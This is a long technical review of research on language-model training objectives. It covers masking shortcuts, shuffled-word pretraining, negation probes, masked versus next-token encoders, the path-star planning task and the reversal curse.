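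The benefit of 40% masking seems to come largely from giving the model more tokens to predict, rather than from removing shortcuts. A higher masking rate also hides more context, so Wettig and colleagues separated the two effects in another experiment by keeping the number of predictions at 40% of tokens while hiding fewer tokens at a time. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 84.5% with 40% of the text hidden to 86.9% with only 5% hidden, even though nearly every local cue was then visible. Hiding more context therefore seems to reduce accuracy. Extra predictions can't explain the PMI-masking results, because every method in that comparison masked 15% of tokens.

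Masked diffusion models, which train on every masking rate from 0 to 1, depend on nearby words too. In *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a trained model, picked one blank and compared its gradient, the direction in which it would push the parameters, before and after hiding eight more tokens. When the eight tokens lay within 4 positions of the blank, the two gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.108 (1 would mean the same direction). When they were spread over 128 positions, the similarity was 0.935, so hiding them hardly changed what the model would learn from that blank.

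They found that both extremes of the masking range waste training. When every word is hidden, the model can learn only the unigram distribution, which it had matched within the first 10,000 of a million steps. When almost no words are hidden, most of the visible ones are too far from the blank to help predict it. Drawing more examples from the middle of the range made training up to about four times faster on one corpus.

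Nearby words carry most of the information in natural language, so relying on them is mostly sensible. It becomes a shortcut when the answer depends on something further away. Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) report in *Masks Can Be Distracting* that masked diffusion models use relevant information much better when it is close by, even though they can use context from both directions. Next-token models have the same bias, so masking alone can't explain it.

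### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

Besides local cues, surface information includes which words occur in the same sentence, regardless of order. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested how much a masked model could learn from this alone in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. They pretrained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence shuffled so that none stayed in its original place. In other versions they shuffled blocks of up to four words. They also made a control corpus by drawing words at random according to their frequency, which removes information about which words occur together.

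Each model then received further training on normal sentences for each task. The table gives accuracy on MNLI and on PAWS, which asks whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. The last column gives accuracy on a grammar test without this further training. The test checks whether the model prefers the correct verb form when another noun comes between subject and verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet ____ on the table". Guessing would score 50%.

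| Pretraining text | MNLI | PAWS | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.1 | 94.5 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled blocks of up to four words | 83.8 | 94.3 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled words | 82.6 | 89.7 | 59.0 |
| Random words by frequency | 71.9 | 58.6 | 65.4 |

Across the accuracy-based tasks, the model pretrained on shuffled words scored only 3.3 points lower than the normal one. Either the tasks don't need word order, or the model learned it from the normal sentences in the second stage. Sinha and colleagues tested this by shuffling the second stage as well, and found that each explanation fit some tasks. Scores hardly fell on two tasks, identifying duplicate questions and judging whether a sentence answers a question, but they fell clearly on PAWS and a few others.

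A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that pretraining taught a model grammar. The same is true of some probes researchers used to look for grammar inside models. One probe was a small network trained to recover, from a model's internal representations, which word depends on which. It did slightly better with the model pretrained on random words than with the one pretrained on shuffled sentences, even though random words contain no grammar.

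For the models, the conclusion is narrower. The experiment shows that co-occurrence is enough for most of these scores, which doesn't mean that a normally trained model uses nothing else. The normal model's 91.2% on verb agreement shows that it had learned a good deal about word order. (On a second agreement test, built from nonsensical sentences, the normal and shuffled models both scored about 68%, with large differences between runs.)

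The shuffled text also contained more order than it seemed. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) pointed out that Sinha and colleagues had shuffled words before splitting them into tokens. The pieces of a word such as "eigenvalue" would therefore stay together and in order, and the model could learn from them that neighbouring positions matter. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance. A simple classifier using the shuffled model's representations could tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence 72% of the time, compared with 80% using the normal model's representations and 50% using those of a model with no information about position.

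Ravishankar and colleagues then tested the models on harder tasks. On two of them the shuffled model again scored close to the normal one, but on six others it scored 8.1 points lower on average. One of the six uses sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where a model has to know who explained the theory to work out who "he" is. On that task the normal model scored 73.5% and the shuffled one 62.9%. The gap was also large on two datasets whose makers had filtered out questions that a model could answer from surface cues.

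Later work largely kept this division. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) concludes that many sentences can be understood without word order, but a minority need it. *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* (2022) finds that order matters more to the masked objective as more of the text is hidden. None of these experiments pretrained a next-token model on the same shuffled text to compare the objectives. However, Ravishankar and colleagues cite work by O'Connor and Andreas in which shuffling words in the more distant context only modestly affected the predictions of GPT-2, a next-token model.

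### Negated statements and misleading words

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested pretrained models, without further training, by inserting "not" into fill-in-the-blank statements of fact. BERT completed both "Birds can ____" and "Birds cannot ____" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence. In their largest set, with about 20,000 facts, the larger BERT model kept its first choice after negation in 45% of cases.

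Masking doesn't seem to be the cause. Transformer-XL, a next-token model, kept its top prediction in 47% of cases on the same set. Two versions of ELMo, an older model that combines left-to-right and right-to-left predictors, did so in 79% and 89%.

Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in the corpus, and that the objective encourages a model to fill the mask with the word from the most similar sentence it has seen, which is usually a positive one. They tested the first idea by training BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative statements, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". The model got 90% of its training statements right but only 20% of new statements it could have inferred from them, so rarity is not the whole explanation. When they trained the same model to label statements as true or false, it scored 100% on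 new statements.

In a second test, they put a misleading word in front of a statement that BERT had completed correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ____", BERT answered "talk". On the largest set, it lost 22% of its correct answers when the added word was random, and 60% when the word was a wrong answer that it had already rated as likely. It still lost 41% when twenty neutral sentences separated the misleading word from the statement. The added word didn't always change the answer. After "Secular?", BERT still called the Quran a "religious" text.

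Neither test shows that BERT predicts text badly. BERT may be ignoring the "not" when a better rule would use it, but its answers may also be good predictions. Text about what birds cannot do is often about penguins, which makes "fly" a plausible next word after "birds cannot", and a word that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again.

Much newer models still make mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight chat models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where almost any city but Madrid would be correct. When a model had correctly answered the question without the negation, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. Because these models answer instructions,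 their errors are harder to explain as merely continuing a text than BERT's were.

Yoon and colleagues also examined the internal components of four of the open models. When negation worked, it weakened the components that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthened others that favour alternatives such as "Paris". The models don't seem to use stored information about the right answer to determine what to exclude. This fits their finding that models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, since a strong answer is harder to suppress.

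### Masked and next-token training compared

Masked language modelling is still a standard way to train encoders, models that turn a text into vectors for tasks such as classification and search. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, compared the objectives far more cleanly than a comparison of BERT with GPT can. Their models had the same architecture and saw the same text in the same order. These are the average scores for models with a billion parameters, after further training on each kind of task:

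| Task | Masked (40%) | Next-token |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Labelling names in a text | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Answering questions | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Search | 80.0 | 78.7 |

About two thirds of the large gap in question answering comes from a single dataset, where the next-token model almost completely failed. The comparison also changes both the training objective and the context available to the model, because the next-token models could use only words to the left during pretraining and had to start using words on the right in the later stage.

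Next-token training was better early on, but combining it with masking did best. With the same total number of steps, models trained on next-token prediction for the first quarter and masking for the rest consistently beat models trained only on masking.

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, found a similar benefit when adapting existing encoders to medical text. They used next-token prediction for most of the extra training, then returned to masking for a short final phase. Average scores were 1.2 to 2.8 points higher in French and 0.3 to 0.8 points higher in English than with masking throughout on the same data. The benefit depended on changes to the first eight layers. When they froze those layers during the next-token phase, the French score fell from 61.6 to 59.3, close to the 58.9 from masking alone. They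 attribute the effect to next-token prediction scoring every position, whereas masking scores only a fraction of them.

Neither study tests for shortcuts, and nearly all their benchmarks are in-distribution. The sentence-classification average includes MNLI and the duplicate-question task, on which RoBERTa did nearly as well after pretraining on sentences with their words shuffled. A five-point advantage on that average could come from understanding the sentences better or from making better use of the words in them.

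Of the two studies, Touchent and de la Clergerie's comes closer to testing for shortcuts. They hid a made-up medical fact in a long document and checked whether the encoder's summary vector showed that it was there. On this yes-or-no question, the encoders with a next-token phase were right 62% of the time and the others 52%. This suggests that the next-token phase helps an encoder retain distant information, but the test contains no misleading local cue. To compare how strongly the two objectives encourage shortcuts, researchers would need to test matched models like these on the negated statements, misleading words and order-dependent sentences that earlier studies used on BERT and RoBERTa.

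## How can seeing the correct answer so far stop a model from learning to plan?

In masked training, the words beside a blank can make it too easy to fill. Next-token training can have a similar problem when the text contains the answer to a question. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each part of the answer while seeing the correct earlier parts. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that on tasks that require planning, this can make the later parts so easy to predict that the model never learns how to begin the answer.

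Their argument is separate from the familiar one about compounding errors, in which even a 1% error rate per token makes a mistake likely somewhere in a long answer. One error can also lead to more, because a model trained only on correct text has never had to continue from its own mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias. A common remedy, scheduled sampling, replaces some of the correct tokens in the training input with the model's own. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) reports that when scheduled sampling was used on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 44.7% to 46.4%. Accuracy on three other sets of problems changed by between −0.1 and +1.3 points.

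With compounding errors, the model has learned a plan, but its mistakes add up as it carries the plan out. If it picks the right next step 99% of the time, a program that checks each step and backtracks after a mistake could still use the model to reach a correct answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a task where such a program wouldn't help, because the model does no better than chance on the first step.

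### The path-star task

In the path-star task, a model has to find a route on something like a railway map, where several lines leave a central station and never meet again. The stations are numbered points called nodes, and the lines are called arms. The model receives a shuffled list of the links between neighbouring nodes, then the start (the central node) and the goal (the last node on one arm), and has to write out the path between them.

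Suppose there are two arms, 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→2→8. The model might receive the links as 9→4, 7→5, 2→8, 7→3, 5→2, 3→9, followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 4. The correct answer is 7, 3, 9, 4.

The only real decision is whether to go from 7 to 3 or to 5. The easiest way to decide is to work backwards from the goal, 4. The only link into 4 comes from 9, and the only link into 9 comes from 3, which is next to the start. The model therefore has to trace the whole path in reverse, without writing any of it down, before it can write the first step.

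Teacher forcing provides an easier way to predict the later nodes. When the model has to predict 9, its input already includes "7, 3", so it only needs to find the link that begins with 3. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

Following the links correctly predicts the later nodes, because the true path follows them. But once a model has learned this rule, the later nodes produce almost no loss, so they no longer train the model to trace the path backwards. Only the loss on the first step can still train it to do that, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a single token is too little to learn from.

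A case with five arms and four nodes to predict after the start shows how well a model can score without planning. If the nodes have labels from 0 to 99, a model that guesses every label at random has a loss of log 100, or 4.61 nats per token. Now take a model that divides its probability equally among the five possible first nodes and then follows the links. Its average loss is

$$\frac{\log 5 + 0 + 0 + 0}{4} \approx 0.40 \text{ nats}$$

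This model has achieved 91% of the possible reduction in loss. Given the correct prefix on unseen graphs, it predicts the first node correctly 20% of the time and the other three every time, so its token accuracy is 80%. But when it has to generate the path itself, a wrong first node takes it down the wrong arm, so it finds the right path only 20% of the time.

The problem is even harder to notice when the arms are longer. With 19 nodes to predict instead of four, the same strategy has a loss of 0.08 nats and a token accuracy of 96%, but still finds the right path only 20% of the time.

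### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a separate model for each shape of graph, using 200,000 graphs with random labels and randomly ordered links. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs, so longer or different kinds of problems couldn't explain a failure. They used a 12-layer transformer called GPT-Mini, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba. They trained each model until it gave the right path for every training graph, and kept training the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data in case they improved late.

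The table shows how often GPT-2 Large was right on unseen graphs. The "first node only" column gives its accuracy when it trained on that node alone. In the other columns, an answer counts as right only if the whole path is correct.

| Arms | Nodes to predict | Ordinary training | First node only | Correct prefix hidden | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
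| 2 | 19 | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 4 | 10.3% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 4 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary training, the model did about as well as picking an arm at random. GPT-Mini and Mamba did the same, scoring 19.1% and 20.2% on the five-arm graphs. Mamba doesn't use a transformer's attention mechanism, so attention can't be the only cause of the failure. The models got every training path right, so they must have memorised the first steps for those graphs instead of learning how to find them.

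To check that the models were following links, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a randomly chosen first node. Except on the twenty-arm graphs, where models had trouble fitting even the training data, the models followed the arm from that node to its end in 96% to 100% of cases, even when it led away from the goal in the prompt. Compounding errors contributed little to the models' failures, since GPT-Mini's accuracy barely fell even on paths of length 40 when it received the correct first node.

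The model did no better when it was trained on the first node only. This means the first node is hard to learn by itself, not that the later nodes draw the model into a bad solution. The link-following cheat does its harm by leaving the model with only the first node to learn from.

Researchers tested this explanation by changing the training text in two ways. In the first, called teacherless training, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct path in the input with dummy symbols but still trained the model to predict every node. The model could no longer find a node by looking up the one before it. On five-arm graphs, the accuracy of GPT-2 Large rose from 19.4% to 99.0%. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it was working backwards.

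However, teacherless training often made the task too hard. GPT-2 Large failed completely on the 19-node paths and the 20-arm graphs. GPT-Mini succeeded only on the smallest graphs, and Mamba didn't succeed on any. In most of these cases, the models couldn't even fit the training data.

In the second change, the model had to write the path from the goal back to the start. Each step then needed only one lookup, and all three models scored at least 96% on every shape except the twenty-arm graphs, where only GPT-2 Large succeeded. Training still used next-token prediction with teacher forcing. The original version failed because the hardest token came before all the tokens that would have helped the model work it out.

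The same two changes also helped a small transformer learn three-digit addition. It needed fewer examples when the earlier digits of the answer were hidden, and fewer still when it wrote the answer backwards. The cheat is harder to identify here, but the leading digits may give some information about the later ones. For example, if the sum of two single digits is at least 10, its last digit is more likely to be small.

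### Why the first step is hard to learn alone

The model has to combine several lookups to find the first node, but the loss depends only on the final result. If one lookup is wrong, the model ends up somewhere arbitrary in the graph. A model that has learned three of four lookups may therefore do no better than one that has learned none, and gets no signal that it is close.

Bachmann and Nagarajan express this in their Proposition 3. Suppose that a task requires a sequence of *l* subroutines, each from a set *C* of candidates with discrete outputs. Suppose also that changing any one subroutine completely changes each of the first *k* tokens of the answer. Then learning the task from those *k* tokens alone takes time of order at least

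$$|C|^{\,l}$$

With ten candidates, a sequence of four subroutines gives 10,000 possibilities, and a sequence of 19 gives 10<sup>19</sup>.

The result depends on several assumptions. The model must have no head start from pretraining, such as having seen path-finding worked out step by step. It must also have no tendency to use the same subroutine at every step. The path-star task does repeat one subroutine, so a model with that tendency would only have to search through |*C*| possibilities. The path must be long enough for the search to be large, and the training set must be too small for the model to memorise every arrangement of the links. Some problems also have parallel solutions that don't need a long sequence of steps.

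Bachmann and Nagarajan say their arguments are empirical and conceptual, and that they have given no formal proof. The proposition makes it plausible that the first node is hard to learn, but it doesn't show that gradient descent must fail on this task.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found a more specific obstacle in a simplified two-layer transformer. They studied the smallest version of the task, with two arms and one node between start and goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan had expected paths this short to be easy. The prompt ends with the goal and then the start. The network can solve the task if its first layer attends one position back, to the goal, and its second layer then finds the goal in the list of links.

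At the start of training, though, the second layer gives every position equal weight, so it can't yet use the goal. The correct answer appears somewhere in the list of links and never at the goal's position. Huang and colleagues prove that next-token training therefore begins by moving the first layer's attention away from the goal and towards the list. These first steps lead the network away from a solution it could represent. The proof covers only this simplified network, with some of its weights fixed.

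They also tested larger transformers on a task without the Clever Hans cheat, replacing the star with a binary tree. The path in the tree branches at every step, so the previous node no longer determines the next one. On two-arm stars, next-token training had stayed at 50% accuracy however many graphs they used. On the trees, accuracy rose with more data and larger models, but in most settings it was still lower than with multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future tokens at once. The cheat therefore seems to cause only part of the difficulty.

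### How much depends on the setup

Other groups have reproduced the original failure. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that ordinary next-token models did poorly on stars with three and five arms. But small changes to the task or the training can make a large difference.

Frydenlund attributes the failure partly to how minimal the task is in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025). Every training example has the same shape, and the goal is always at the end of an arm. The model never sees an easier version of the problem that would let it learn one lookup at a time.

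Frydenlund trained small left-to-right transformers on 100 million freshly generated graphs, but ordinary training still failed, even when the graphs had only nine nodes. Several changes made small graphs learnable. One was to hide or replace random parts of the correct prefix, so the model could not rely on following links. This is milder than teacherless training, which hides the entire prefix.

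Other changes left the prefix fully visible. In one, the prompt named a random node on the correct arm instead of always naming the last one. The model only had to copy the node if it was the first on the arm, needed one backward lookup if it was the second, and so on up to the full problem. The easier examples helped the model learn the full problem, and training on arms of different lengths worked for the same reason. In both cases, the model learned to find the first node even though it could still use the Clever Hans cheat.

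These results weaken the claim that the cheat itself prevents learning. They fit better with the idea that predicting the first node gives the model too little to learn from. Proposition 3 assumes that a model has to find the whole sequence at once, but the easier examples reward it for getting one or two lookups right.

Frydenlund also questions whether the task measures planning. In one experiment, the model first had to list the arms, giving the first and last node of each. It learned to write a correct first node, but not to match it with the last node of the same arm. Matching them requires following an arm to its end, but not choosing between arms. The hard part seems to be reconstructing an arm from shuffled links. This is partly because the model reads left to right and can't update what it computed for an earlier link after reading a later one. When the links of each arm appeared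 in order, mixed in with those of the other arms, ordinary training worked on small graphs.

None of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the graphs grew. Naming a random node succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions closer to the original experiment, with a fixed set of training graphs and 100 labels. The experiments show that next-token models can learn the task, but success depends on the details of training.

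Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, found that whether next-token models learn to find the path can depend on which tokens the loss covers. Bachmann and Nagarajan had trained their models to predict only the path, whereas ordinary pretraining would also score the list of links, since it scores every token in a text. When Trainin and colleagues included the list in the loss and trained on up to 50 million different graphs, next-token models found the correct path over 95% of the time in most settings. With the same number of graphs but the loss on the path alone, the models failed. Trainin and colleagues suggest that predicting the links makes a model represent the structure of the graph, but they leave the exact reason open.

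Even the successful models learned slowly. They first mastered single links, then stopped improving for a long time before they could find whole paths. Some graph shapes remained unsolved after 50 million examples, whereas models in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments learned the reversed task from 200,000 examples.

Masked diffusion models can fill in a path in any order, so they started at the goal and worked backwards, one lookup at a time. This let them learn from far fewer examples than next-token models needed. When Trainin and colleagues asked for only the first node, the diffusion models could no longer use this strategy, and the two kinds of model needed similar amounts of data. The researchers conclude that the diffusion models had found an efficient shortcut and hadn't learned to look ahead. The shortcut gives the right answer in this task, so it is a problem only when someone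 uses the task to measure planning.

A next-token model can also search a graph if it writes the search down. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from suitable training examples and apply it to new graphs. Depth-first search follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then goes back and tries another. At each step the model only has to find an unvisited neighbour or, if there is none, go back, so it doesn't have to identify the right branch in advance. In the path-star task, by contrast, the model must choose the right branch before it has written any steps.

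This limits what we can conclude from the path-star failure about current chat models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model may already have traced the path in its reasoning by the time it writes the first token of its answer. Trainin and colleagues point out that models need dedicated training to use these intermediate steps.

### When the graph is in the model's weights

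In all these experiments, each prompt contains a new graph. The result is very different when a model uses information that it stored in its weights during training.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models on a single large path-star graph, with paths of 6 to 10 steps. Some training examples covered a single link, giving the model a node and asking for a neighbour. Others gave the last node of an arm and asked for the path to it from the centre. The test used arms whose individual links had appeared in training but whose complete paths had not.

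Next-token models did well on graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, reaching 100% accuracy in some cases. They could learn the first node even when it was the only token the path examples trained them to predict. Models had failed to learn this token when the prompt contained a graph of about 20 nodes, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues reproduced that failure.

They explain the difference by how the model stores the graph. One possibility is an associative memory, which works like a lookup table. Each node *u* has an arbitrary embedding Φ(*u*), and a separate matrix *W* records which nodes are linked. The model's score for *v* as a neighbour of *u* is

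$$\Phi(u)^{\top} W \, \Phi(v)$$

The table contains only individual links, so finding the first node from the end of an arm would still take a sequence of lookups. The alternative is a geometric memory, in which the embeddings themselves reflect the shape of the graph, and the score is simply

$$\Phi(u)^{\top} \Phi(v)$$

If all the nodes on an arm have similar embeddings, the model can find the first node in one step by choosing the neighbour of the centre whose embedding is closest to the goal's.

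The trained models had embeddings of this kind, with the first and last nodes of the same arm closer together than those of different arms. They developed these embeddings even when they trained only on individual links, without examples of complete paths. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed at their initial values, the models could memorise links but failed to find the first node.

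The geometric memory took longer to form. On a very small graph, a model could store the links as a lookup table after two training steps, but needed about 100 to arrange its embeddings by arm. Language models learn text in a similar order, with local statistics first and wider structure later. The lookup table already predicts every link, so it isn't obvious why training goes on to produce anything else. Noroozizadeh and colleagues partly explain this by how gradient descent behaves in a simpler network, but leave the question open for transformers.

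On large graphs, the models succeeded only if they saw every link in both directions during training. The method also requires each node to keep the same neighbours throughout training, so that the embeddings can gradually come to reflect the graph. If every prompt arranges the labels differently, the embeddings have no fixed structure to reflect.

### From graphs to stories

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that teacher forcing causes similar problems in story-writing. In their example, Alex and Bob are friends who want to defeat an evil king. Bob suddenly turns against Alex but fails to stop Alex's plans. Later, Bob reveals that he was a double agent and failed on purpose. The writer would need to plan this explanation before writing the betrayal.

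During training, the model predicts the explanation after seeing the betrayal. It can learn to write an explanation that fits the earlier events without learning how a writer plans those events with the explanation in mind. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that such a model would introduce arbitrary twists and then force explanations onto them. They didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. The largest model in their experiments was GPT-2 Large, which is much smaller than current models.

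The conjecture is uncertain because stories differ from path-star graphs. In a path-star graph, the prompt determines the first step, so a model that guesses could have worked out the answer but didn't. A story's opening doesn't determine its twist, so even the best possible predictor would spread its probability over many continuations. By the chain rule, a model that got all these probabilities right would write stories as well planned as those in its corpus. The conjecture is therefore that training fails to produce such a model, and the graph experiments show only that this can happen on one kind of task.

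A corpus of stories also has features that the path-star task lacks. Some plots resolve in a few sentences and others take a whole novel, which resembles the mixed lengths that helped Frydenlund's models. Words keep roughly the same meaning across stories, whereas the labels in the path-star task have no meaning outside a single graph. Frydenlund concludes that the problem is unlikely to affect more complex tasks, or will affect them much less. That is also an extrapolation from small graphs, since Frydenlund didn't test stories either.

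*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested how far ahead models plan in ordinary text by using a model's internal state, partway through a piece of written reasoning, to predict the tokens that followed. For the next two positions, the correct token was among the top five predictions more than half the time. Accuracy then declined, except on tasks with a regular pattern. This suggests limited planning, but it doesn't show that teacher forcing is the reason. Later tokens are also harder to predict because a text can usually continue in many ways.

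If the conjecture is right, it might help to put the useful steps in the training text before the decision that depends on them. In the graph experiments, models can learn to find a path when the text is ordered this way. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that it is unclear how to do this for stories, because a published novel rarely comes with the plan its author worked from.

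## Why can a model learn a fact in one direction and miss it in the other?

The models that memorised a large graph could find paths through it only if training had included every link in both directions. Language models have a similar difficulty with ordinary facts. After training on "A is B", a model often can't produce A when asked about B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* and tested for it using invented celebrities, whom no model could have encountered before.

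A typical fact was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a next-token model from OpenAI, on 30 paraphrases of each fact. For 30 facts the name always came first, and for another 30 the description did. A further 30 appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that such statements can be turned round. The table shows how often the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, answered new questions correctly:

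| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. When training put the name first and the question gave the description, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random one, so it hadn't learned even a weak link from the description to the name. Smaller GPT-3 models and Meta's Llama-1 failed too, and a dataset more than ten times as large didn't help.

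Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. It could name a child when given the parent from each pair only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which orders GPT-4's training data stated these facts. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, but Llama-1 models without post-training had the same gap.

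When a fact was in the prompt, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it correctly at least 96% of the time. The reversal curse therefore concerns facts stored in a model's weights.

### The prediction that next-token training leaves out

The probability that two names A and B occur together can be split up in two ways:

$$P(A, B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B)$$

If A always comes first in the corpus, next-token training fits P(A) and P(B | A) but not P(A | B).

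Berglund and colleagues suggest that each training step may add information about B to the model's representation of A without adding information about A to its representation of B. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves a version of this for simplified models, in which training strengthens the weight from A to B but not the weight from B to A. Experiments found the same asymmetry in transformers with several layers. *DiffER* (2026) describes a transformer's feed-forward layers as a one-way memory, in which a key retrieves a value but not the reverse.

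In principle, what the model has learned is enough to work out the answer with Bayes' rule:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A)\,P(B \mid A)}{\sum_{A'} P(A')\,P(B \mid A')}$$

The sum runs over every candidate A′, so the model would have to evaluate everyone who might be the answer. The loss on these texts doesn't reward this.

In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) tested four open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, that had trouble naming a child when given the parent. For each of 512 parents, they listed 64 possible children and measured the probability the models gave the parent's name after "[child]'s parent is". The highest-scoring child was correct 87.9% of the time. Scoring each child's name after the parent's name was correct 73.4% of the time, even with a correction for how probable each name is on its own. The second method did better on another set of facts,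 in which the parent was the famous one. A model can therefore hold the information needed to answer a reverse question without being able to produce the answer.

### Dependence on the order of prediction

The chain rule works in any order. A text of D tokens has D! possible orders of prediction (six for three tokens), and all of them should give the text the same probability. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) give that name to a model's failure to meet this condition. Such a model may be optimal in the order it was trained on but poor in others. In one of their examples, a database lists each football player's name before the player's position and nationality. A model could memorise the whole database and still invent names when asked for players of a given nationality.

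They trained small models on made-up pairs of keys and values, each several tokens long. The table gives accuracy on unseen questions:

| Training | Value from key | Key from value |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 100% | 0% |
| Next-token, with a token-by-token reversed copy of each text | 100% | 0% |
| Masked, at a fixed rate | 21% | 22% |
| Masked, at a new random rate for each text | 100% | 100% |

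Reversing the tokens in the training text doesn't help because it also reverses the names. The model learns to write "Barrington Daphne" after the description, but the correct answer is "Daphne Barrington". *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reverses the text but keeps the words of each name in their original order.

Fixed-rate masking lets a model use context from both directions, but it rarely hides a whole name. At BERT's rate of 15%, all four tokens of a four-token name are hidden together about one time in 2,000. If the rate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as in masked diffusion, this happens one time in five.

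The benefit was smaller on more realistic data. In 10,000 fictional biographies, random-rate masking recovered 68% of full names from birth dates, compared with 0% for next-token training. On Wikipedia passages, random-rate masking answered 7.9% of backward questions correctly, compared with 4.3% for next-token training. Next-token training did better on forward questions about those passages, with 14% correct compared with 11%.

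Reversing every statement would also be a mistake, since "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply "Bob likes Alice". Kitouni and colleagues tested this with one-way relations. A next-token model trained on extra, unmarked copies of the statements with the names swapped made the wrong inference 44% of the time, while the model trained with random-rate masking never did.

### Which predictions masked training needs

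In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined which part of masked training helps a model recall a fact in both directions. Besides ordinary masking, they tested a hybrid in which a next-token model first reads a copy of the text with blanks, such as "____ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and then learns to write out the full sentence.

Each test fact appeared in training in one order only, although many other facts appeared in both. The answer to the reverse question is the source, the entity that came first in the training statement. Ordinary next-token training scored close to 0%. The other results were:

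| Dataset | Masked | Hybrid | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns of results compare different models as well as different objectives. On the nonsense words and the celebrities, the masked model was a version of BERT with 340 million parameters, while the hybrid was Gemma-3, a Google model with 4 billion. The last column is a cleaner test because it changes only which tokens training can hide. When the source was always visible, the models could see both entities and read in both directions, but they never had to predict the source, and they failed completely.

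The same happened in the forward direction. When Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model on "A > B" but never hid B, it couldn't complete "A > ____", even though B had been in its input at every step. A model apparently doesn't learn to produce an entity it has only used as context.

Predicting the source was necessary but not always enough. On the abstract symbols, masked training succeeded reliably only when it hid the source at some times and the target (the other entity) at others. The successful models had also learned more than an association between two words, since after training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they didn't complete "glon are more dangerous than ____" with "femp".

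Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for signs that the models stored each fact once, in a form usable in both directions. They compared the internal states from which the models produced B given A and A given B. These states were far apart, and in the masked model a reversed fact looked much like an unrelated one. A linear classifier also couldn't tell whether a step from one fact to another led to its reverse or to certain other facts. They conclude that the models store each fact as two separate entries, one for each direction.

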